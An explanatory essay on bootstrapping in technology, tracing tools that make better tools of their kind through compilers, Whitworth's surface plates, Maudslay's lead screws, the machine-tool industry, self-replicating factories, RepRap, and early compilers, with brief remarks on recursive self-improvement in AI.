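# Bootstrapping problems in technology: whether a tool that builds better tools of its own kind comes first or follows

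## The chicken-and-egg problem in tools that make tools

In technology, bootstrapping means starting a process that needs its own product as an input by using something cruder that doesn't need it. Compilers are the usual example. A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text programmers write, into instructions a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for example, is written in Rust, so no computer can run it until an existing Rust compiler has translated it. *Bootstrapping the compiler*, a chapter of the rustc-dev-guide, explains that the first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, an older language. That version was abandoned long ago, and now the only way to build a modern Rust compiler is to use a slightly older one.

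Other technologies also help build their own successors. Machinists use lathes to cut the screws that go into better lathes. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. AI is a more recent example. By May 2026, models made by the AI company Anthropic were writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

Tools like these raise two questions that people often treat as one. The origin question is how anyone made the first one, when the normal way to make one is to use another. The order question is whether the self-improving tool drives progress in its field or benefits afterwards from progress made by other means. The origin question has an old, general answer, but the order question has none, and the evidence on it differs from tool to tool.

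### How the regress ends

In *On the Improvement of the Understanding*, left unfinished at his death in 1677, Spinoza considered an argument that people cannot work iron because a smith needs a hammer, and making that hammer requires another hammer and other tools, and so on to infinity. People do work iron, so the argument must be wrong. Spinoza explained that people began by using the instruments nature gave them to make very simple things, slowly and badly. They used those to make harder things with less labour and a better finish, and progressed by stages to complicated machines. He used the example to reject a similar argument about knowledge, that finding the truth requires a method, and finding that method requires another method before it.

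Jewish texts more than a thousand years older also contain the puzzle. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic teaching, lists ten things that God created at twilight before the first Sabbath. Some authorities add "tongs, made with tongs", as the phrase is translated in *English Explanation of Pirkei Avot 5.6* on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. In the Talmud, also translated on Sefaria, Rabbi Yehuda argues that a smith can make tongs only with other tongs, so the first pair must have come from the hand of Heaven. An anonymous questioner answers that a person could form tongs in a mould and align them without other tongs, so the first pair was human work.

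In Spinoza's answer, the hammer developed through a long series of tools, each a little better than the last, so it may be hard to say which object was the first hammer. In the other answer, the first pair of tongs is made in a mould and all the rest are made by a different process. Both answers deny the premise that every tool of a kind needs an earlier tool of the same kind. The regress sounds convincing because this premise is true of nearly every hammer in use, but a single exception is enough to end it.

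A seed tool is the first tool in a line, which its makers produce by other means, such as handwork or a different programming language. It can be poor, because its makers may need it only a few times and can make up for its faults with patience. Tongs that grip badly will still hold a bar long enough to forge a better pair. A slow compiler that translates correctly still produces a program that does everything its source code specifies.

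Jakubovic and Petricek (2022), in *Ascending the Ladder to Self-Sustainability*, describe how programmers solve this problem for a new language. The designer writes a compiler for the language in the language itself, then translates that compiler by hand into an existing language such as C. The translated version can already run, so the designer uses it to compile the original. The result is a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code, and the designer can then discard the C version. People who come to the language later, as newcomers to Rust do, find only a compiler written in the language it compiles.

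Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Below it the process degenerates, and above it each machine, if properly arranged, can build others more complex than itself. This limit hardly matters for hand tools, because the smith makes up for whatever the hammer lacks. It matters more for software that is supposed to improve itself unaided. Yampolskiy cites critics who think such software would need more than human ability to get started, a kind of "Catch 22". One way around this is for people to do the early rounds. Yampolskiy uses the term "indirect recursive improvement" for human scientists writing better and better AI software with better and better software tools.

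### Why the order question stays open

A seed explains how a line of tools could begin, but not where the later improvements came from. A tool can be necessary for making its successor and still contribute little to making it better. For example, every new version of the Rust compiler has to be compiled by an older version, but the older version only translates the source code. Programmers think of any better features and write them into that code. The older compiler may have helped them by catching mistakes, but they might have managed nearly as well with a version five years older.

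Chips show more clearly how hard it is to tell whether better tools caused an improvement or resulted from it. Suppose that chips double in speed while engineers design them on faster and faster computers. The chips may have improved because faster computers let the engineers handle designs that were previously too difficult. Or the gain may have come from better ways of printing small transistors on silicon, with the engineers' computers becoming faster only as a result. Both histories start with the same machine and go through the same generations of machines. To choose between them, a historian has to ask what the engineers would have achieved if they had kept their old computers.

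Readers debated this in the comments on *Recursion Magic* (2008), a blog post about self-improving machines by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One commenter wrote that computers help build better computers and code editors help build better code editors, so technology as a whole snowballs. Another agreed that editors help, "but not by much", arguing that a significantly better editor requires better concepts and that a moderately good editor is enough to write it. Neither had measurements, but the second argument shows how a tool can follow its field even though it is used at every step, because past a certain quality, a better version helps little in making the next one.

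### Loops, one-off gains and generation time

In an improvement loop, someone uses a tool to make a better tool of the same kind, then uses that one to make the next. For example, a machinist might cut an accurate screw on one lathe, fit it to a second lathe, and use that lathe to cut a more accurate screw. Jakubovic and Petricek call the effect "innovation feedback" and give an example from software. If programmers add a way of typing real mathematical notation to their programming system, they can use the notation to write a 3D game and also to rewrite the part of the system that handles mathematical notation.

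A one-off gain is an improvement that feeds back only once. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, which translates a program and also makes it run faster without changing what it does. Running the compiler on its own source code produces a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same source code produces the same result again, because it applies the same optimizations, only faster.

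Yudkowsky allows for one exception. Some compilers might search for optimizations until their time runs out, and a faster one would then find more of them. Say the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, so that it gets 20% more searching done, and say (unrealistically, as Yudkowsky notes) that extra searching always pays off in proportion. The second round then adds a fifth of the first gain, the third a fifth of the second, and so on:

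1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

The compiler ends up 25% faster. Let k be each round's gain as a fraction of the previous round's gain, here 0.2. If k stays constant and below 1, the total gain is finite, however many rounds there are. If k is 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and if it is above 1, every round adds more than the one before. Yampolskiy gives a similar illustration, with a gain of perhaps 20% on the first application, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. Both sets of figures are invented to illustrate the process and don't describe the performance of any real compiler.

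In a sustained loop, each round's gain raises the next round's gain or rate of progress. An example would be an AI system that designed a successor better than itself at designing AI systems, which then did the same. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point. Yampolskiy's test is whether the system "gets better at getting better". Engineering a faster type of memory could pass this test, but adding more chips of the type it already has would not, even if the system ran faster afterwards.

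The pace of any loop also depends on its generation time, which is the time from using one tool to having its successor in use. If engineers start designing a chip in January and have computers that contain it two years later, the generation time is two years. If each turn improves the tool by 10%, a loop that turns once a year makes the tool 10% better after a year, while a loop that turns every month makes it about 3.1 times as good (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

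### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the speed of the whole cycle, so speeding up other stages helps little. When AI made writing code much faster at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck because staff could not review the code as quickly as it arrived.

The standard way to calculate the effect comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the fashion for computers with many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in real workloads did what Amdahl called data management housekeeping, which seemed to need doing one step at a time. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve this work but was most unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors could therefore raise total speed by five to seven times at most, however many there were. Amdahl called effort on the parallel part "wasted" unless the sequential part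 sped up by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper has no equations. The formula that now bears Amdahl's name came later:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part the tool improves, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that part. If a job takes ten hours and the tool helps with half of it, p is 0.5. If the tool makes that half ten times faster, s is 10 and those five hours shrink to half an hour. The whole job then takes 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even a tool that did its half instantly would leave five hours of work, so the whole job can never go more than twice as fast.

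| How much faster the tool makes its part | Whole job, if the tool's part is half | Whole job, if the tool's part is nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times faster | 1.82 times faster |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 9.17 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 |

If making the next tool in an improvement loop takes ten months and the current tool helps with half of the work, a tenfold better tool cuts the total to 5.5 months. Another tenfold improvement saves less than two more weeks. By then nearly all the time goes on the half the tool doesn't help with, so a modest improvement there saves more time than a large one in the tool. The loop can keep getting shorter only if the tool comes to help with almost every stage or someone speeds up the remaining stages by other means.

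Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but people with faster tools often take on bigger jobs. Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that on larger problems the sequential part can shrink to a negligible share, and large numbers of processors then become very efficient.

A strict ceiling also requires that neither half of the job can substitute for the other, and research may be more flexible than that. Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked what this meant for research output if coding had once been half the work. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would at most double output, by letting researchers spend all their time on that other half. They would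 then need only twice as much code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa concluded that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, and estimated the gain in each researcher's output at around 2.5 times. The estimate depends heavily on counting lines of code. Kwa accepts that AI may use more lines for the same function, and that some of the new code may be barely useful, in which case the true gain could be below two times.

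### Three questions for each case

Someone studying a tool that makes its own successors can ask three questions. One is what the original version was, and how much of it came from handwork or some other technology. Another is which stage took the most time in a generation and, importantly, whether the tool itself could shorten it. A third is whether the cycle of tools building better tools sped up, ran steadily or stopped. Faster progress in the field is weak evidence of a faster cycle, because more money, more engineers or a discovery made elsewhere can produce it while the tool's contribution stays the same.

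## Machine tools that made more accurate machine tools, 1770 to 2010

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal. The most common is the lathe, which spins a piece of metal while a cutter takes shavings off it. Machinists make most parts of a machine tool on other machine tools, so errors can pass from one generation to the next and accumulate. Accuracy still improved greatly in British workshops after 1800, because machinists had ways of finding an error without a more accurate object to compare with. They used these methods mainly on flat surfaces, which guide the cutter in a typical machine tool, and on screws, which move it.

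### Three plates that correct each other

A machinist can check whether a surface is flat by laying a ruler across it, but only if someone has already made a straight ruler. Early makers of surface plates, the flat iron slabs that workshops use as references, avoided needing one by filing and rubbing two plates until they fitted each other. This method was flawed because a slightly domed plate and a slightly hollow one also fit, as Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains.

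The Manchester toolmaker Joseph Whitworth described how he made plates flatter than his planing machine could, in an account reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. He planed two plates as accurately as the machine allowed, coated one thinly with colouring matter and rubbed the other over it. The colour would have spread evenly on two true surfaces, but it always appeared in spots and patches, which marked the high points. He removed these with a hand scraper and repeated the test. Once the two plates matched, he adjusted a third to fit both. The third plate was necessary because a domed plate and a hollow plate can fit each other, but no third plate can fit both.

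A little algebra shows why. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the middle of the three plates, counting a hollow as a negative bulge. Two plates touch all over only if the bulge in one fills the hollow in the other, which means that the two heights add up to zero. If all three pairs match, then:

a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

The first two equations make a and c equal. The third makes their sum zero, so both are zero, and therefore b is too.

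Weinhoffer (2017), in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, sets out a six-step version in which the worker rubs the plates together, usually with a fine abrasive between them. The plates start out roughly flat. Call them A, B and C:

1. Rub A and B together, taking turns at which one moves, until they match. Suppose A ends up domed and B hollow.
2. Hold A still and rub C on it until C matches. C is now hollow, like B.
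3. Rub B and C together. Two hollow plates touch only near their edges, so the rubbing wears down the edges and leaves both plates flatter than A.
4. Hold B still and fit A to it. All three plates are now about equally flat, but B is slightly domed and the other two are slightly hollow.
5. Rub A and C together, which flattens both.
6. Fit B to C.

The worker repeats the cycle until the plates are flat enough for the job.

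*Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* shows that three saddle-shaped plates can match in all three comparisons even though none is flat. If each plate is square, with two opposite corners high and the other two low, turning one face down onto another puts its high corners over the other's low corners, so they fit. To catch this error, the worker repeats the comparisons with one plate of each pair turned by 90 degrees. High corners then meet high corners, and the colour marks them.

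Scraping improved on grinding because a scraper cuts only where the worker presses it. According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, Whitworth considered grinding unreliable, since the grinding powder could leave a plane untrue and the error in one plate could spread to the other. An 1877 book by Goodeve and Shelley, quoted in the Royal Society's *Scraping a surface plate*, describes the worker moving the tool back and forth over a small area and taking off minute shavings or fine powder. The scraper itself doesn't have to be accurate, because the colour shows where the plate is too high and each stroke removes so little metal that the worker can stop in time.

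A workshop can use a finished plate to find the high spots on other surfaces, including the slideways that guide a machine tool's cutter. A planing machine with straighter slideways cuts flatter surfaces, which need less scraping before they go into the next machine. Handwork continued, however. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 paper, notes that the accuracy of a standard measuring machine depends directly on its slideways, and that makers produced these by scraping or by rubbing with abrasive.

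Whitworth did not invent the three-plate method. From 1825 he worked in the London shop of Henry Maudslay, the leading toolmaker of the previous generation. Joseph Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916), excerpted in Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, quotes the engineer James Nasmyth, who also worked for Maudslay. Nasmyth recalled that Maudslay's workers made plates in threes, rubbed each on each, finished them with steel scrapers and kept them on their benches for daily use. He called the method "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Nasmyth was remembering events from decades earlier, but he had no evident reason to shift credit from Whitworth to Maudslay, who was long dead.

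Whitworth refined the method and got other engineers to adopt it. The Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate* records that the British Association saw one of his plates at its Glasgow meeting in 1840. An 1887 obituary in *Engineering*, reprinted by Grace's Guide, conceded that others had proposed the true plane and all of Whitworth's other notable productions before him, but still ranked him among the great inventors for pushing these ideas until the trade accepted them.

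### Screws that inherit their errors

In a screw-cutting lathe, gears connect the spinning workpiece to a long threaded rod, the lead screw. As the lead screw turns, it moves the cutter along the workpiece, and the cutter cuts a thread. If the lead screw has 30 threads to the inch and turns once for each turn of the workpiece, the new screw also has 30 threads to the inch. If the workpiece turns twice as fast as the lead screw, the new screw has 60. A lathe that Maudslay built about 1800 had 28 interchangeable gear wheels and a lead screw of 30 threads to the inch. It came with sample screws of 16 to 100 threads to the inch.

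Gears change the spacing of the thread but don't remove its errors. If the lead screw is too long by one part in a thousand, so is every screw the lathe cuts from it, and if the thread is uneven at some point, the copy is uneven there too. Someone therefore had to make the first lead screw without a screw-cutting lathe, and then find a way to make copies more accurate than the original.

The idea of copying from a lead screw was already three centuries old. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, traces it to a 1483 drawing of a lathe with a lead screw and an adjustable slide for the cutter, apparently for threading wood. Roe credits Maudslay with combining a sliding tool-holder, a power-driven lead screw and change gears in a machine solid enough for precise work in metal.

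Roe describes several ways of making a screw thread from scratch. Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works in Birmingham, made a screw seven feet long and six inches thick with hardly any machinery. He fitted paper round a cylinder, took it off, ruled slanting lines on it in ink, put it back and pricked the lines through into the metal. He then joined the dots with a file, cut out the spaces with a hammer and chisel, and smoothed them. Finally, he cast a block of lead and tin round the rough thread to make a temporary nut, fixed cutters to the nut and turned it along the screw by hand, so that the rough thread guided the cutters that finished it.

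Other makers wound two wires side by side round a rod, took one off and soldered the other in place as a thread. Maudslay preferred to set a sharp, crescent-shaped knife at an angle against a turning cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The knife bit into the surface and drew the cylinder along at a steady rate while a second tool cut the thread. The knife's angle, which he set with a large graduated wheel, fixed the thread's spacing. The knife was a good starting tool because it needed no earlier screw and worked quickly enough for Maudslay to make hundreds of screws and choose the best. He used those as the lead screws of the first lathes, around 1797.

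Maudslay then worked on the errors that remained. Holtzapffel, in *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, reports that Maudslay turned the lead screw end for end, used different parts of it in turn, and sometimes ran two lead screws at once. In the last arrangement, a jointed bar connected the nuts of the two screws and the middle of the bar moved the cutter. If the errors of the two screws at some point are e₁ and e₂, the cutter's error is:

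(e₁ + e₂) / 2

If one screw is four thousandths of an inch ahead of where it should be and the other is two thousandths behind, the cutter is only one thousandth ahead. Repeating this with new screws keeps shrinking the errors that differ from one screw to another, but not an error that all of them share.

Detecting a shared error of length required an outside standard. After great effort, Maudslay produced a brass screw about seven feet long that was less than a sixteenth of an inch off against standard measure. Gears could hardly correct so small an error, because a correction of one part in a thousand would need a wheel of 1,000 teeth working with one of 999. Maudslay instead mounted the cutter on the short arm of a bent lever, whose long arm was ten times as long and slid along a straight bar. When the bar was parallel to the cutter's path, the lever made no correction. Tilting the bar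 by an inch over the whole length shifted the cutter by a tenth of an inch, spread evenly along that length. Correcting an error of a sixteenth of an inch would have required a tilt of five-eighths of an inch. The next screw would then come out at the right length, even though the lead screw that guided it was still too long.

Spreading the correction evenly along a screw cannot remove local unevenness, which makers had to detect before they could remove it. Maudslay and a friend named Barton, who used a different method, each made a 15-inch screw of the same pitch. The two screws agreed along their whole length when placed side by side, and both makers thought them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them through a pair of microscopes like those used to read astronomical instruments, measuring groups of 20, 50 or 100 threads at different places. He found the screws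 full of errors. Some parts were coarser than others, and the angle of the threads wobbled. Holtzapffel adds that both men then tried again and eventually succeeded.

Better measurement mattered at least as much as better cutting. A machinist could not have discovered from Maudslay's lathe alone that its screws were uneven, and a more powerful lathe would have cut the same uneven screws faster. The microscopes that revealed the unevenness came from astronomy, which was outside the cycle of using lathes to cut screws for other lathes.

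### The accuracy that workshops reached

The Henry Ford considers a Maudslay lathe from about 1800 the world's oldest industrial machine tool of its precision (*Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800*). Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020) compares the flat surfaces that Maudslay and Whitworth made. The table lists the figures for those surfaces alongside Maudslay's long screw.

| Date | Work | Accuracy in inches | In millimetres |
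|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | Parts cut on Maudslay's production lathe | Several thousandths | About 0.1 |
| About 1810 | Maudslay's seven-foot brass screw | Within 1/16 over the whole length | 1.6 |
| Before 1831 | Maudslay's flat surfaces | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| From the 1830s | Whitworth's flat surfaces | About 0.00001 | 0.00025 |
| 1855 | Smallest step on Whitworth's measuring machine | 0.000001 | 0.000025 |

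The library gives no test results for its claim that Whitworth's surfaces were a hundred times flatter than Maudslay's, so the fourth row is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The last row describes a measuring machine, not something a workshop could cut. Research Press explains that the machine had a wheel with 250 divisions, connected to a worm gear and screw that reduced the motion so much that turning the wheel by one division moved a flat metal face a millionth of an inch. The operator raised a small metal piece between this face and the end of a standard bar. When the gap was slightly too wide, the piece fell under its own weight, and narrowing the gap by one more division held it up.

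Whitworth's measuring machine depended on both earlier lines of work, since it needed true flat faces and a good screw. In this improvement loop, good surfaces and screws made better measurement possible, and better measurement showed how to correct the next surfaces and screws. Much of the loop depended on toolmakers training other toolmakers. Maudslay employed Whitworth, Nasmyth, Joseph Clement and Richard Roberts, who all became prominent toolmakers. *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009) maps who trained whom among the leading British engineering firms of 1750 to 1850. Maudslay had almost twice as many such links to later firms as any other employer. Whitworth started work for Maudslay in 1825 and opened a business in Manchester in 1833, so training a generation of toolmakers could take most of a decade.

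### Marx on machines that make machines

Makers of the earliest factory machinery relied largely on hand tools and on wood. In 1841 a witness told a British parliamentary committee that "tools" used to mean simple instruments such as hammers, chisels and files, but now meant machines costing from £100 to £2,000 each (quoted in Robertson, 1966, *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*).

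Karl Marx saw this as a turning point in economic history. In MacLeod and Nuvolari's summary of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), craftsmen at first built the new machines by hand, so modern industry still depended on the kind of production it was replacing. Industry could "stand on its own feet" only when it began "to produce machines by means of machines". Marx thought growth would then sustain itself. He wrote that machinery had made a constantly increasing share of England's machine tools only since about 1850.

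Marx probably put the date too late, at least for the leading firms. Roe quotes an engineer who apprenticed at Maudslay's firm in its heyday and recalled that it had built nearly all of its own lathes. The historian A. E. Musson, whose work MacLeod and Nuvolari discuss, found that machine-making was well established as a separate British industry by the early 1840s. But 457 of the industry's 677 firms in the 1851 census employed fewer than ten men, so Marx and Musson may both be right, since many small makers may still have worked mainly by hand when the best-known ones did not.

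Marx's account also doesn't settle whether a tool that builds better tools of its own kind comes first or follows. Once machines make machines, industry no longer depends on handicraft for its equipment, but the improvements may still come from something other than the machines themselves, as they do with the Rust compiler.

### Guns, sewing machines and bicycles

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg built on Marx's outline with evidence from the United States. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) and a companion paper, he argued that improvements came mostly from solving customers' problems. At first, firms that needed machines built their own. As demand grew, specialist machine builders appeared, and some of these later specialised further in machine tools. The specialists could survive because industries with quite different products, such as guns,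 sewing machines and bicycles, all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal parts to exact sizes. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". A machine tool maker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution, with small changes, to the others.

Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, used the records of one firm, Brown and Sharpe of Rhode Island, to follow this process in detail. Joseph Brown had tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few buyers, and made clocks instead. In the late 1850s the firm won a contract to mass-produce a sewing machine. Brown's four main machine tool inventions then came out of particular production problems, and three of them began with a request or suggestion from someone else:

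- During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, who ran a nearby rifle factory, asked Brown to build turret lathes, which hold several cutters on a revolving head. Brown added a head that turned by itself and used the lathes for sewing machines as well.
- Howe also noticed that workers still made twist drills by hand and asked Brown to mechanise the job. The result was the universal milling machine, which cuts with a rotating toothed wheel and proved useful for many other tasks.
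- In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, the head of the sewing machine department, persuaded Brown that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely.

The fourth invention was a milling cutter that kept its shape when workers sharpened it. The firm Brown and Sharpe both used and sold Brown's inventions. It shipped an average of 54 machine tools a year in the 1860s and 1,861 a year in the first five years of the twentieth century.

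The bicycle industry followed the same pattern. The first American "Columbia" bicycle was made in a corner of a sewing machine plant in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1878. Bicycle makers needed ball bearings with perfectly round, very hard balls of equal size, which only grinding could produce. They also formed wheel hubs on new turret lathes, which railway engineers later used to make a locomotive part. When demand for bicycles fell, many bicycle firms turned to cars. Rosenberg cites an estimate that after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30% of all machine tools, more than any other customer.

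Workers also took the skills with them when they changed firms. Thomson identified 106 prominent people who had worked at Brown and Sharpe. Almost 70% moved to other firms, including makers of machine tools, sewing machines, guns and cars. More than half of the 106 received patents that Brown and Sharpe did not use.

### Whether the customers or the tools led

Some evidence favours the opposite view, that better tools came first and made new products possible. The best-known example is James Watt's steam engine of 1775. According to *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983), the engine would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's new boring machine, which could make a cylinder round enough for it. The machine preceded Watt's engine, but it also bored cannons and belonged to a line of boring mills that ironworks had developed because customers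 for cannons and earlier steam engines wanted more exact work.

MacLeod and Nuvolari sorted British machinery patents from 1780 to 1849 by whether the inventor used such machines or made them for sale. In most branches of factory machinery, users took out more patents than makers. In lace machinery, for example, users took out 81% of the patents and makers 12%. Users were also mainly responsible for the radical inventions, and makers for the small refinements that followed. But makers led in machine tools, perhaps because these were one step removed from the goods that users sold and took more specialised knowledge to design.

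Thomson found something similar in American lathe patents. Between 1900 and 1921, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 22% of the country's machinists but 59% of its machine tool workers, and they produced 44% of the lathe patents. If using lathes were all that mattered, their share of patents should have been closer to 22%. Being near the people who built machine tools seems to have helped inventors, though the correlation can't show how. Inventive machinists may also have moved to these states for the jobs.

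The two findings are compatible. Customers usually decided which problem was worth solving, and toolmakers' experience made it more likely that someone nearby could solve it. Carlsson judges that from 1850 to 1900 demand from customers mattered more than new technical possibilities. The largest exception Carlsson describes is the electric motor, which toolmakers had not invented. From 1892 factories began to give individual machine tools their own motors, replacing the overhead shafts and belts that had driven whole workshops from one steam engine. Electric motors made larger and faster machine tools practical.

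None of this evidence isolates the effect of using machine tools to make better ones. To do that, a historian would have to know how well Brown could have designed the milling machine of the 1860s with the lathes of the 1830s. He could probably have built one, since skilled fitters could correct a cruder lathe's work with files and scrapers. It is less clear that he could have sold hundreds at a price sewing machine factories would pay. On this reading, better tools mainly made good machines cheaper and more numerous, while the ideas for new ones came from work in other industries.

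Rosenberg's account may not apply to every technology that serves many industries. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, found that the account fits computing well where the main customers are technologists. It fails in the commercial markets where computing has created most of its value, because buyers there have to invent new ways of doing business as well as adopt the technology.

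### The tool industry's own productivity, 1958 to 1980

Duke and Brand (1981), in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*, written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that output per hour in American machine-tool making grew by an average of 1.1% a year between 1958 and 1980, compared with 2.8% in manufacturing as a whole. This suggests that machine tools did not strongly improve their own production, because the firms that make them should have been among the first to benefit. Growth was also unsteady. Output per hour peaked in 1966, fell by more than a fifth over the next five years and was still about 4% below the peak in 1980.

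Much of the explanation is that the industry made complicated machines in small batches, with a lot of skilled labour for each one, while its customers made thousands of identical parts. Duke and Brand point out that the mass production that machine tools make possible generally can't be used to build machine tools. So as the tools got better at mass production, the gain went increasingly to the customers' factories.

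The business cycle made this worse. Firms postpone buying machines in bad years, and from 1966 to 1971 the industry's output fell by about 11% a year. Because skilled machinists were hard to replace, employers kept many of them on with too little to do, so hours worked fell by only about 7% a year. Output per hour therefore fell, even though the industry still knew how to make the tools.

Numerical control, the main technical advance of the period, spread slowly. With it, a machine tool follows instructions punched on a tape instead of being guided by hand. A survey of more than 350 companies found that it cut machining time by 35 to 50%. Machine tool builders began to use it in their own work in the mid-1950s, but most were small firms that found it expensive. In 1976–78, only 2% of the machine tools in use in the United States had numerical control, as did only 7% of those up to ten years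 old. The controls became cheaper and more reliable when transistors and integrated circuits, again from a different industry, replaced electric relays.

Better machine tools reduced the demand for machine tools. Between 1963 and 1976–78 the number in American factories hardly changed, while the factories using them generally produced more. A customer who can replace two old machines with one new one buys fewer machines, which leaves the makers with less income and less reason to expand. Each improvement therefore partly held back the next, whereas a sustained loop would need each one to help bring about the next.

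Output per hour is an imperfect measure of the loop because it reflects the work needed to make a machine tool and may miss much of the improvement in the tool itself. American output also suffered from imports, which grew from well under 10% of the units American buyers purchased before 1973 to 21% in 1978, and foreign makers may have done better. Still, output per hour grew at less than half the rate of manufacturing in general for 22 years, which is hard to reconcile with a strong loop. Assembly, fitting and small-batch work were the bottleneck, and faster cutting did little to relieve it, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

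### Factories and printers that copy themselves

No lathe has ever made a complete copy of itself without help. Robertson mentions that in the late nineteenth century many Cincinnati firms ordered one lathe from a reputable maker and then built copies of it. The lathe cut many of the parts, but foundries supplied the castings, steelworks supplied the cutters, and machinists did the planning, fitting and assembly.

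Closure is the share of a production system's parts and processes that the system can supply itself. A system with 100% closure could make a complete copy of itself from raw materials and energy. If closure is c, measured by weight, each tonne of imported parts is enough for 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new equipment. That is two tonnes at 50% closure, ten at 90%, and 25 at 96%.

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group worked out how a factory on the Moon might copy itself. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, proposed landing a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would make parts and assemble them into a second factory within about a year. For closure, the group required that the factory be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory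 that could make every part but needed ten years to make its electric motors would fail the last condition.

The planners thought that closure of 90 to 96% was realistic. The other 4 to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", named after the nutrients an organism needs in small amounts but can't make for itself. These would be light items that are hard to manufacture, such as microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings. Microelectronics would be especially hard to make on the Moon, because the equipment for making chips is a bottleneck even on Earth.

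Even a small share of imports can limit growth. If the number of factories doubled every year from one, there would be 1,024 after ten years. At 96% closure, each new factory would need four tonnes of parts from Earth, so the 512 factories built in the tenth year would need 2,048 tonnes. Imports would have to double every year too, and once rockets or suppliers on Earth could not keep up, new factories could be built only as fast as the parts arrived. The 90 to 96% figure is an untested design estimate, because NASA never built the factory.

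RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a desktop 3D printer that could make some of its own parts. It melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers, and can print the plastic connectors and brackets used in the frame of another RepRap. The first parts had to come from a commercial 3D printer. In May 2008 the first version, named Darwin, had a working copy whose printed parts had all been made by another RepRap. Within minutes of being assembled, the copy printed a part for a third machine.

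The 3D printer Darwin could print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Builders had to buy the fasteners, motors, circuit boards, steel rods, bearings and heated nozzle, and assemble the machine by hand. Mendel, a smaller and simpler model, followed in 2009 and needed the same kinds of bought parts. People had designed its improvements, and printing a copy did not by itself make the copy more accurate than the machine that printed it. The print head ran along the steel rods, so how straight it moved depended mainly on how accurately a factory had made them.

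## Compilers that compile themselves, 1951 to 2026

The first RepRap could print about half of its own parts, and its builders had to buy the rest. A compiler can produce the whole of its successor, because the successor is a file. It needs a computer and source code that someone has written, but no outside parts. Copying a file also adds no errors, whereas a lathe passes the unevenness of its lead screw on to every screw it cuts. The best-known compilers have still improved slowly, and little of that improvement has come from recompiling them, even though a compiler would seem a good candidate for a tool that could keep improving by working on itself.

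### What counts as the first compiler

In 1951 Corrado Böhm, an Italian graduate student in Zurich, submitted a thesis that described a programming language, a machine to run it and a compiler. The compiler was the first to be defined in the language it translated, according to Knuth and Trabb Pardo's *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (1976). Every statement in the language stored a value. To jump to another part of a program, the programmer stored a new position in the variable π, which held the machine's place in the program.

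The whole compiler had 130 statements, including a routine for loading the finished program. Many of the statements checked the input for mistakes. The compiler translated a formula in a single pass, so a formula twice as long took about twice as much work. Heinz Rutishauser, who was working on the same problem in Zurich, had a method that repeatedly went back to find the innermost parentheses, so doubling a formula's length often quadrupled the work.

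Nobody built Böhm's machine, so *A history of compilers* (Sestoft, 2014) lists his compiler as theoretical. Shape of Code's *The first compiler was implemented in itself* calls it the world's first actual compiler and "not a paper exercise", apparently counting a complete program even if no one had run it. Even with the machine, Böhm would have needed a seed tool, because someone would have had to translate the 130 statements by hand or with another program.

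The word "compiler" came from Grace Hopper, whose team had a program called A-0 running on the UNIVAC computer by the spring of 1952. Hopper used the word in its ordinary sense of putting something together from existing documents. A-0 copied ready-made routines from a library into the right places in a new program. Even in A-2, a version from late 1953, programmers had to write the machine instructions themselves to test whether one number was larger than another.

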